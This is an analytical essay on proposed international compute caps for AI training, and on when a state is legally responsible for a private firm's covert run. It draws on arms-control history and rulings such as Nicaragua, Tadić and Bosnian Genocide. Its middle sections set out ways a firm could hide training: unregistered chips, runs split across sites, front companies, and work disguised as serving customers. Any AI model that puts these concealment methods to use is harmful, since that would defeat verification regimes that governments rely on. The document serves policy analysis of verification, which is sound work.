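# Private firms, deniability and state responsibility for covert AI training

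## What does a compute cap ask of states, and what can a private firm do about it?

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation that developers may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several research groups have proposed that states adopt one by treaty, to slow or stop the development of systems the groups consider dangerous. But treaties bind states, and private companies train most of the leading models. If a company secretly exceeds the cap, its government may say that it neither ordered the work nor knew about it. How far that defence protects the government depends on the law of state responsibility, the part of international law that determines when a state is responsible for a wrongful act.

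No compute cap appears to be in force as of October 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight schemes for restricting AI development or verifying such restrictions. All eight are proposals, and only four give a number. One of the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles, but they concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

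Governments have made narrower commitments. In 2024 the United States and China reached an understanding about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons, but it covers only how models are used and doesn't restrict their training. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a compute cap, since it places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 operations to train, but it doesn't ban any training run because of its size.

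### Counting a training run

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it performs well on example data. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The total depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the figure from Scher and colleagues.

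The MIRI draft would have made that run illegal, because it bans training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval beforehand and must train under monitoring. Training below 10^22 FLOP is unrestricted. Existing models have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training, because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 and nobody could recall the openly released ones. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposed bans, one starting at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

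Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit computation instead. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, so a fixed cap would allow steadily stronger models. For that reason, their draft also restricts some AI research.

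Regulators can observe chips more easily than the computation done on them. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that computing hardware is a physical asset and so easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. Frontier training also needs thousands of specialised chips from a very narrow supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all of those circuits, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used alongside them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward over searching for secret data centres. They add that developers are learning to spread one training run over several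 sites, so a search for one big building could miss it.

Researchers disagree about whether inspectors could police such a cap today. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation and would need about five years of serious effort to become able to. Scher and colleagues think the scheme in their MIRI draft would be technically sufficient at once. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group would require of the inspected state. Harack and colleagues want checks that also protect military and commercial secrets, whereas the MIRI draft would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips and require operators to switch off hardware that nobody can verify.

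### Why the registration limit is so low

The MIRI draft requires states to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents and to keep it in a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips in a large data centre.

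An H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOP/s) in the 16-bit number format. Real training runs fall short of that peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data; 40% is a reasonable assumption for the share they achieve. The sum then runs as follows:

- 16 chips × 990 × 10^12 FLOP per second = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second at peak
- 1.58 × 10^16 × 0.40 = 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second in practice
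- 10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) = 1.58 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

So the owner of an unregistered cluster could break the ban only by running the cluster without pause for five years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and an 8-bit format that doubles the chip's speed. On either estimate, the ban's protection comes from this delay, and doubling the size of the cluster halves it. The table uses the same 16-bit format and 40% utilisation as the five-year estimate.

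| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

A stricter compute cap stops more of the dangerous training, but it is also easier to evade because the violator has less to hide. A violator could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP by running 1,000 chips for a month. The chips would cost over $30 million at 2025 prices, which many companies could afford. Exceeding a cap of 10^27 FLOP would take about 100,000 chips running for most of a year. Scher and colleagues think investigators would easily find a site of that size, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 chips.

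### Sneakout and breakout

Arms-control analysts distinguish two ways of violating an agreement. In a breakout, a state openly violates or leaves the agreement and races ahead before others can respond. In a sneakout, it appears to comply while doing the forbidden work at hidden sites or through undeclared activity. The terms come from the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, where usage varies. *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (Henderson 2021) notes that "breakout" can mean either abandoning the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or reaching weapons capability too fast for anyone to intervene.

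Nuclear history suggests that sneakout is more likely than breakout. *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (Acton 2014) lists six countries that the International Atomic Energy Agency had found in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden activities that they should have reported, and none had tried to divert declared material that was under inspection. Acton calls this rational, since the agency is good at monitoring what states declare but much weaker at finding what they conceal. The sample is small and includes only violators who were caught, but any state that hid its work successfully would add to the count of sneakouts. A state can also try sneakout and then breakout, as North Korea did when it left the treaty in 2003 after its secret work had come to light.

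A government that breaks out has to withstand sanctions, and perhaps air strikes, from other governments, while a company that openly trained above the cap would face its own country's police, courts and electricity suppliers. Unless its government protects it, a company's only realistic route is sneakout.

### Why a company cannot withdraw

A treaty binds the states, and sometimes the international organisations, that have joined it. Companies do not join treaties, but this was not a problem for many earlier caps because they limited things that governments owned. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the tonnage of warships, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A cap on AI training, however, would mostly restrict the property and staff of private companies.

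States have handled that problem before by writing the obligation into domestic law. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Department of Commerce wrote regulations for American firms. A compute cap would work the same way. Each government would promise the others that nobody under its jurisdiction would exceed the limit, and would then make exceeding it an offence at home. If the legislature never passed such a law, a company that exceeded the limit might have broken no law, although its government could already be in breach of the treaty.

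The right to withdraw also belongs to states rather than companies. The MIRI draft lets a state withdraw when extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that the Chemical Weapons Convention also contains. A company can lobby its government to withdraw, but the draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the state would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The company can also ask for an exemption, which the draft allows for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Neither option would help a firm that wants to build a more capable general-purpose model.

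### What the company can do, and where its government may stand

That leaves evasion, which can take three forms. The company may conceal the work at home, by keeping chips off the register or by disguising training at a declared site as permitted work, such as answering customers' queries with an existing model. Scher and Thiergart expect cheaters to split a training run across many modest sites, and they give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that might have to be monitored for this reason.

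A private firm may respond to a compute cap by relocating. Its home state is where it is registered or where its controlling owners are, and the host state is where the chips run. These can be different countries, and the engineers can be in neither. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to operate chips remotely in a third. Each of the three governments sees only part of the project, and that part may look harmless.

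The company may also act through intermediaries. A front company, whose apparent business conceals its real purpose, can buy the chips or rent computing time, and a shell company with hardly any business of its own can hold the assets. A firm can easily combine these methods, for example by using a shell company to buy chips for a site abroad and running them from its headquarters.

The government may be directing the work, meaning that it ordered the run or kept control of it. It may be tolerating the work, meaning that it knows and does nothing. Or it may not know. Most writing on verification concentrates on governments that cheat. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to defeat an agreement will come from "well-resourced state actors", and Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal questions out of their analysis. This simplification is sensible for finding hidden chips, because a method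 that catches a government will usually catch a company too. It helps little once the chips have been found. An inspector who finds 1,000 undeclared H100s in a warehouse, held in the name of an obscure company, sees the same racks whether a ministry ordered them, tolerated them or did not know about them. Deniability is a state's ability to disclaim knowledge or control in a way that others cannot easily disprove, and it depends on these cases looking alike to an inspector.

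### The two legal questions

In such a case, the first of two questions under international law is whether the act was the state's own. Lawyers call this attribution, and the standard tests for it are in the articles on state responsibility (the ILC Articles), which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. If a government directed the run, the company's conduct may count as the government's, in which case the state itself has broken the cap.

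If a company's training run was not the state's own act, the state may still be responsible for doing too little to prevent it. The state then answers only for its own failure, such as never checking a register or ignoring a warning. International lawyers call the underlying duty due diligence, which requires a state to take the measures reasonably available to it to prevent certain harms or breaches by private actors.

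What a state must do to comply depends on the kind of promise it has made. An obligation of conduct requires a proper effort. A doctor, for example, owes a patient competent treatment and has not breached that duty if the patient dies despite receiving it. An obligation of result requires a stated outcome. A baker who has agreed to deliver a wedding cake on Saturday is in breach if no cake arrives, even if the baker worked hard to make it.

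A treaty's wording does not always make clear whether a state must achieve a result or only make a proper effort. In the MIRI draft, each party "ensures" that large clusters are in declared facilities but makes only "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales. On an ordinary reading, the first is an obligation of result and the second an obligation of conduct. But in a 2011 advisory opinion, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a state's "responsibility to ensure" that its mining contractors follow the rules required diligence and did not guarantee success. A government that did not know about a hidden cluster on its soil would still be in breach of an obligation of result, but it may have met an obligation of conduct if it had made a proper effort to find out.

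## Why would a firm hide a training run, and what could give it away?

Whether a government could have known about a secret training run depends partly on whom the firm was hiding it from. A firm that fears its own government will conceal the run from local officials as well as foreign inspectors, while one that works with its government has to deceive only the inspectors.

### Motives for secrecy

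The 2025 essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* discusses why an AI company might conceal its most important work. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI systems do so much AI research that progress becomes extremely fast. The essay is openly speculative and does not assume a compute cap, but most of the reasons it gives for secrecy would still apply under one.

A firm's commercial motive for hiding a training run is to protect its lead. Revealing a breakthrough may push rivals to invest more, so the firm may prefer that they underestimate its progress. It also has less reason to publicise a model it mainly wants for its own research. A cap would probably strengthen the commercial motive, because a firm that ignored the cap while every competitor obeyed it would gain a lead the others could not lawfully close.

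A company may also fear its own government. Officials alarmed by job losses or the risk of catastrophe might slow the company down, close it, or nationalise it and take control of the model. If the company hides a training run for this reason, officials who later have to explain the run to other states may be telling the truth when they say they didn't know about it.

A firm may also hide a training run that its government knows about and may have asked for. A state that expects a large strategic advantage from the first very advanced system will want to use it for national security, and military projects are usually secret. Secrecy also makes it harder for foreign spies to find something worth stealing. If officials discover a run that the company hid from them, they may decide to let it continue in secret.

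### Reasons not to hide

The essay gives practical reasons why AI companies have mostly built in public so far. Investors want to see users and revenue, and engineers are more likely to apply to a company they have heard of. A company may also need customers to use its current model in order to train the next one. Employees may leak, and foreign intelligence agencies may find out anyway. The essay concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

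Fundraising is a serious obstacle only for a large project. The essay's main guess is that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and it cites privately financed projects of that size, including the Channel Tunnel (about $21 billion in current money) and the Gorgon gas project ($54 billion). But the investors in those projects knew what they were paying for. A company that planned to break a cap would have to mislead its investors or make them accomplices. A large firm could pay for a run just above 10^24 FLOP out of its ordinary budget, without raising money from investors.

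A cap backed by domestic law would add criminal liability, so executives and engineers could go to prison. The firm also could not openly sell its model without raising questions about how it was trained. How much this deters people depends on how likely they are to be caught. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the non-profit research institute Epoch AI studied the smuggling of AI chips to China in breach of American export controls. It assumed that journalists and authorities had detected about a quarter of the trade, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. Epoch drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the figure is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. The trade grew from 2024 to 2025 despite the criminal penalties.

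### What people inside and outside the firm would know

Several kinds of evidence, held by different parties, could expose a hidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, reviews methods for checking compliance with rules on AI. Among the methods that need no new technology, it puts most weight on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. It treats financial audits, suppliers' records, satellite images and public sources as supplements, because a determined violator could evade each of them or because each covers only part of the problem. The paper considers runs that use thousands of chips for several months. A run on 1,000 chips could break a 10^24 FLOP cap in a month, and the same methods may work less well at that smaller scale.

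Employees know the most. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers had named in papers on three well-known models:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The developers used different definitions, and the lists probably leave out many people who might notice a violation, such as data-centre builders and suppliers' staff. But these were flagship products, and a company that wanted only to train a model in secret could manage with fewer people. The number may also fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use but of unclear effectiveness, because their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

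A whistleblower's claim also has to be believable. The essay on secret intelligence explosions warns that the public might dismiss an employee's report of a dramatic advance as hype. Under a cap, an employee could make a more modest claim that inspectors can check, such as that a certain building contains 1,000 undeclared chips. The government learns of the claim directly if the employee reports it to a national regulator, but may not hear of it for months if the employee takes it to a foreign embassy.

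Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the company's cooperation, using informants, intercepted messages and computer intrusions. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work. A foreign agency may therefore know about a covert run before the host government does, but it may not tell that government because it wants to protect its source.

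### Chips, power, buildings and money

Chipmakers and server manufacturers know who bought their products, and sometimes where the products went. Nvidia has inspected large orders on site. Reporting collected by Epoch AI describes a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap shows that a supplier can hold figures that would alert a government, though it doesn't prove smuggling. Sales records become less useful after a resale, because the manufacturer may know only the first buyer.

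Electricity use is hard to conceal at a large site, and the utility is the first to see it. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly double that with its share of the server and cooling. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would therefore use about 1.4 megawatts, comparable to a thousand American homes and less than many factories. A cluster of 500,000 would need about 700 megawatts, a large part of a nuclear reactor's output, although newer chips do the same work with less power. The utility's meter does not reveal what the customer is computing. Baker and colleagues think that patterns in power use may help distinguish training from running a finished model but are too coarse to be conclusive.

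Outsiders can find many data centres. According to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* (2026), Epoch AI maps American sites from satellite images, building permits and other local legal documents, and lists their costs, power and owners. Local authorities issued those permits, so some of this evidence comes from government files. But an image of a data centre doesn't show which company is renting the machines inside. Spotting large sites is also less reliable when training is spread over many smaller ones.

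Spending leaves records with the company, its banks, its investors and the tax authority. An auditor can check whether the money going in and out adds up. Baker and colleagues point out that a company can forge documents, but that doing so is riskier when its own accountants may report it. The amount spent depends on the size of the run. At 2025 prices, a stock of 500,000 H100s would cost nearly $16 billion, about 500 times as much as a cluster of 1,000.

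| Evidence | Who holds it first | How the host government could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chipmakers, server makers and resellers | Customs files, or reports that it requires from sellers |
| Electricity use | Utility or grid operator | A request to the utility |
| Buildings | Owner, local planning office and satellite operators | Its own permit files and commercial images |
| Spending | Company, banks and investors | Tax returns and audits |
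| Knowledge of the work | Employees and contractors | Complaints and interviews |
| Secret intelligence | Domestic or foreign agencies | Its own agencies, or a warning from another state |

If the company and its chips are in different countries, this evidence is divided between those countries. The state hosting the chips can ask the utility about the site, while the company's home state is usually better placed to examine its accounts and question its managers.

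Even within one country, someone has to connect the evidence of a hidden run. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a 2026 forum post, compares this task to anti-money-laundering work, in which investigators combine scattered records. The post mentions an expensive commercial database of data centres and a tool that developers in Ukraine built to estimate the country's computing capacity from public procurement records. A government could commission something similar. Without it, the customs service, the tax authority and a local planning office might each hold a relevant file while no official knew about the run.

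Baker and colleagues suggest working out who is to blame by looking at whether a violation was reported. A cloud provider or host government should normally notice a violation on its own machines or territory before an international inspector does. If it reports the violation, suspicion falls on the company it reported, and if it stays silent, it may be complicit. Silence is reasonable evidence of complicity for a site using 700 megawatts, but much weaker evidence for 1,000 chips in a warehouse, which an honest and fairly careful government could miss.

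### How much could someone hide?

The most detailed public estimate of a hidden stock of chips is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to locate the world's AI chips, move them into monitored data centres and raise the permitted level of AI capability in step. The two governments don't trust each other, so the group had to estimate how many chips one of them could hide.

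Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises the method in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce, and investigators would trace the rest through customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The group expects this to account for 98.5% of existing chips.

The group estimated that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the agreement, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone would later discover the project. One branch of the scenario uses a smaller stock of about 500,000, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start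 of 2029.

Such a stock could break a low cap very quickly. With the 16-bit format and 40% utilisation used for the smaller clusters above, the calculation is:

- 500,000 chips × 990 × 10^12 FLOP per second = 4.95 × 10^20 FLOP per second at peak
- 4.95 × 10^20 × 0.40 = 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP per second in practice
- 10^24 ÷ (1.98 × 10^20) = about 5,050 seconds, or just under an hour and a half

The same chips would pass 10^27 FLOP in about 58 days. Yet the AI Futures Project considers a project of this size slow, because it would have only one four-hundredth of the world's computing capacity. The group calculates that the covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. A participant in the online discussion of the scenario thought it might take even longer, because he believed that most chips fail after about five years and a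 covert project might be unable to replace them.

These estimates help in judging how long the other side can tolerate some cheating, but they don't settle whether a state has broken its promise. Under a treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP, even a run of an hour and a half on 0.25% of the world's chips would exceed the limit.

### Could a private firm do it without state help?

The estimates in Plan A are for a government that deliberately diverts chips with the help of its customs service, police and utilities. A private firm would not have that help. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant could not see who besides the American and Chinese governments could attempt a covert project with even 100,000 hidden chips. Another expected both governments to have more computing power and knowledge for such a project than any outsider.

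The smuggling figures suggest that private actors can do more than this. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is more than the 500,000 in the Plan A branch, and roughly 3% of the world's stock at the time. The largest single operation in Epoch AI's list allegedly diverted about 141,000, or about 0.6% of the same stock, which is a larger share of the world total than the hidden project has in Plan A.

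But moving chips is easier than assembling and running them in secret. The 660,000 chips passed through many separate operations, and vendors described orders of a few hundred or a few thousand. Reselling the chips is also legal inside China, so buyers had little need to hide from their own authorities. A single firm running 500,000 chips would have to secure power, buildings, staff and billions of dollars without alerting a government that was enforcing the cap. A company probably couldn't keep this hidden for long unless officials helped or chose not to act.

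A firm could much more plausibly act alone with 1,000 chips, so the cap's level affects how believable a government's claim of ignorance is. If the limit is 10^27 FLOP, a violation requires so much equipment that other states can reasonably suspect official help. At 10^24 FLOP, a company could break the limit with a cluster that its government had failed to notice.

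## When does international law treat a company's act as the state's own?

If inspectors find that a company has secretly trained a model above the cap, its government will probably point out that the company is private. That helps the government's legal case, because international law does not usually treat the conduct of private people and companies as the state's own, even if they are its citizens or are registered there. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) give two reasons for this rule. It limits a state's responsibility to conduct that involves the state as an organisation, and it recognises that people acting on their own account are independent of the authorities. Anyone who wants to hold the state responsible for the training itself has to show that one of a few exceptions applies.

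Courts and tribunals rely on the ILC Articles, even though the Articles are not a treaty and the United Nations General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001. The United Nations has compiled extracts from decisions that refer to them. The Articles are default rules, so states negotiating a compute cap could agree on stricter ones.

### Attribution and breach

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation that binds it at the time. If a company trains a model at ten times the limit, the training is the state's wrongful act only if it is attributable to the state. Training by a ministry is attributable to the state, but it breaches no obligation if the model stays under the limit. Conduct includes omissions, so a state's failure of due diligence can itself be a wrongful act.

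Article 2 does not require proof that the state meant any harm or that another state suffered damage, although a particular treaty may. A government also cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its own law. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled against Germany for refusing to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal. Germany argued that its neutrality orders forbade the passage, but the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to allow it. Similarly, a state could not defend a training run by one of its ministries by arguing that no domestic law prohibited it.

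### Officials and companies with public powers

Conduct is easiest to attribute to a state when a state organ carries it out, meaning a person or body that forms part of the government. Article 4 covers ministries, legislatures, courts and armed forces, at local as well as national level, whether or not their activity is commercial. If a provincial science bureau trained a model above the cap, the training would count as the state's act, even if nobody in the national government knew about it. Giving the bureau a separate legal identity would not change this.

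Under Article 7, officials who exceed their powers or disobey orders still act for the state, provided they act in an official capacity. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had used their status and the means it gave them. If an army laboratory ignored the cap against its minister's instructions, its state would be in breach for the same reason. Nor could the state use its leaders' ignorance as a defence if the people who did the training were officials acting in that capacity.

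Article 5 extends attribution to companies that domestic law gives some governmental authority. The International Law Commission gives the examples of a security firm whose staff guard a prison and an airline that carries out immigration checks. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. Training a model is normally a commercial activity, so Article 5 would rarely cover it. But a government might give companies public powers to enforce a compute cap. If it authorised a private auditor to license data centres, and the auditor knowingly licensed an illegal cluster, the licence would be an act of the state, but any training the auditor did on its own machines would not be.

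### Instructions, direction and control

Most accusations about a private developer would rest on Article 8, which attributes the conduct of a person or group to a state that instructed, directed or controlled it. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the rule. The International Law Commission explains that the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and that the wrongful conduct must have been an integral part of that operation. Showing that a ministry controls a company's budget is therefore not enough to show that it controlled the training run.

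The same requirement applies when the state owns the company. National legal systems generally treat a company as separate from its shareholders, and international law respects that separation unless the company is a mere device for fraud or evasion, as some front companies are. Even if the state founded the company by a special law and owns every share, international law still presumes that the company's conduct is its own.

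A tribunal that hears claims between the United States and Iran has applied this distinction. In *SEDCO* (1987), a state-owned Iranian oil company had in effect seized property, but the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct it. The tribunal did attribute companies' conduct to Iran in other cases, including *Foremost Tehran* (1986), where there was evidence that the government had used its ownership or control of a company to achieve a particular result. An accuser therefore needs evidence of how the state used its shares, such as a minister's letter telling the board to start the training run.

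### How much control is enough?

International courts have disagreed about how closely a state must control a group before the group's acts count as the state's. In the 1980s the United States paid, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that this support gave the United States so much control that everything the contras did, including killing prisoners and kidnapping civilians, was an American act.

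In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice declined to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States. It accepted that the contras depended heavily on American support, but thought they could have committed the abuses without American control. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, Cassese (2007) reads this to mean that the United States must have either ordered the particular operations or forced the contras to carry them out. The court did hold the United States responsible for arming and training the contras. It also attributed to the United States the acts of a separate group of Latin American agents, who worked on direct instructions from American military or intelligence staff.

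The appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower bar in *Tadić* (1999). It had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, because some of the charges against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, applied only in international wars. The answer depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. The judges found no test for this in the law of war, so they took one from the law of state responsibility.

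They kept a strict test for private individuals, who act for a state only if it gave them specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards. For an organised group with a chain of command, "overall control" by the state was enough. This requires the state to help plan or coordinate the group's operations as well as finance and equip it, but does not require proof that the state ordered each operation.

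In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), a case Bosnia brought against Serbia, the International Court of Justice had to choose between the tests. Its judgment on attribution concerned the massacre of Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in 1995. Serbia argued that the crimes were not attributable to it because the Bosnian Serb army had committed them, according to the American Society of International Law's *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*. The court agreed that they were not attributable, finding that the officers responsible were neither organs of the Yugoslav state nor completely dependent on it, and that the state had not had effective control.

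The judges did not feel bound by the Yugoslavia tribunal's views on state responsibility, because its job was to try individuals. They rejected its overall control test because a test suitable for classifying a war might not be suitable for deciding whether a state was responsible for a crime. They also thought the test went beyond the three grounds in Article 8 and would make states responsible for too much. They still found that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide, according to the press release on the International Court of Justice's judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007).

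The best argument for the effective control test is that a state should be responsible only for its own decisions. If a state gives a group money and weapons, and the group chooses to kill a prisoner, the state did not make that choice. The state can still be responsible for the support if the support itself broke a rule. Similarly, a government may rent computing power to a dozen AI companies without choosing what each one trains. A looser test could make it responsible for illegal training runs that it had no part in.

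The best argument for overall control is that, without it, a state could easily avoid responsibility for a forbidden act by paying and equipping others and helping them plan it, but never giving the order that effective control requires. Cassese, one of the *Tadić* judges, argues that this would defeat a basic purpose of the law. He adds that the International Court of Justice never showed where its effective control test came from. The court cited no state practice in 1986, the International Law Commission then relied on that judgment, and in 2007 the court relied partly on the Commission. In his view, state practice supports effective control only for private individuals, who could otherwise shift the blame by claiming to have worked for their government.

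Other lawyers dispute Cassese's evidence. Marko Milanović argued in 2006 that the precedents in *Tadić* do not support overall control. One concerned Iranian revolutionary guards who were performing government functions, so no test of control was needed. Another concerned whether Turkey had jurisdiction in northern Cyprus. Cassese replies that the judges in both cases were in substance deciding whether the state was responsible, and that they did not require proof that the state had given specific instructions. Even if he is right, cases about armed groups and occupied territory are a weak guide to technology companies.

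*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007), from the *Bosnian Genocide* case, defended overall control on narrower grounds. Al-Khasawneh considered it the better test when the state and the group share the aim of committing international crimes. A ministry and a developer that both want to exceed a compute cap also share an unlawful aim. But exceeding a cap would ordinarily breach a treaty rather than constitute an international crime, so his argument does not directly cover it.

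The International Court of Justice would therefore probably apply the effective control test if the dispute reached it. Suppose a ministry supplied a company with chips and helped plan its research, but let the company decide the size of each training run. Under that test, the state would probably not be responsible for an illegal run. It might be responsible under the overall control test, if the judges were willing to treat a company like an armed group. A company has a chain of command, but Cassese describes the groups covered by *Tadić* as normally military or paramilitary.

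### Adopting a private act afterwards

A state can also make a private act its own after the event. Article 11 applies if the state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own", and only to the extent that it does so. In 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, but did not treat the original seizure as Iran's act. It treated holding the hostages as an act of the Iranian state from the point when Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved the occupation and decided to continue it to put pressure on the United States.

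Praise alone would not normally be enough, since governments often express support for conduct without accepting responsibility for it. The International Law Commission requires a state's adoption of conduct to be clear and unequivocal, although the state can show it through actions as well as words. The Commission also sees good reason to give an unqualified adoption retroactive effect. In an arbitration over lighthouses, for example, the tribunal held Greece responsible for a breach of contract that Crete had begun while it was still part of the Ottoman Empire, because Greece had endorsed the breach and continued it after acquiring the island.

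### Five versions of one training run

Suppose State A has joined a treaty that forbids its parties to train models above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft. Firm F, a company registered in State A, secretly trains a model there using 10^25 FLOP, which would take about a month on 10,000 H100s. State A has broken the ban if the training is attributable to it.

| How Firm F came to train the model | Is the training attributable to State A? | Deciding fact |
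|---|---|---|
| On a ministry's order | Yes | The order covered this run |
| Under a state contract that leaves the methods open | Usually not | Whether the contract required a run above the cap, or officials controlled the run |
| As a state-owned company acting commercially | No | The state did not use its ownership to obtain the run |
| With officials' tacit approval | Probably not | The officials knew but gave no instruction |
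| Alone, after which the state takes over the model | Only if the state adopts the training as its own | What the state says and does about the run |

The ministry's order satisfies Article 8 because the ministry is an organ of State A and Firm F is acting on its instructions. The order can be secret, and it need not mention FLOP as long as it covers the training run that took place. Firm F's conduct is still attributable to State A if the minister had no power under domestic law to give the order.

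Under the contract, the ministry might ask for a model that translates intercepted messages and leave Firm F to decide how to build it. If the firm could have done this below the cap, State A gave a lawful instruction. The International Law Commission considers that a state does not generally accept the risk that a contractor will carry out lawful instructions unlawfully. State A would probably be responsible if nobody could meet the specification without exceeding the cap, because the ministry would in effect have ordered the violation. The parties would then argue about how much computation the job needed. State A would also be responsible if its officials ran the training day to day, because it would then have effective control, even if the contract required Firm F to respect the cap.

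If State A owns Firm F, the firm's separate legal identity protects the state from attribution as long as the firm trained the model for its own commercial reasons. The case is harder if the state's representatives on the board voted for the training run. They may have done so because they expected a profit, as any director might, or because the government wanted the model. In the second case, State A used its ownership to achieve a particular result, and the firm's conduct should be attributed to it.

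Tacit approval suits a government that wants deniability. If State A's officials learn of the training run and let it continue, Firm F is not following an instruction, and the officials' silence is hardly the clear adoption that Article 11 requires. State A may still be responsible for staying silent. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, without needing to show that it had laid the mines in its waters, because it knew, or must have known, about them and did not warn other states.

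State A's position gets worse if its officials do more than keep quiet. An official who privately tells Firm F to finish before the next inspection is arguably directing the run. The International Law Commission treats even informal guidance to private companies as conduct of the state, but that doesn't automatically make the state responsible for everything a company does in response.

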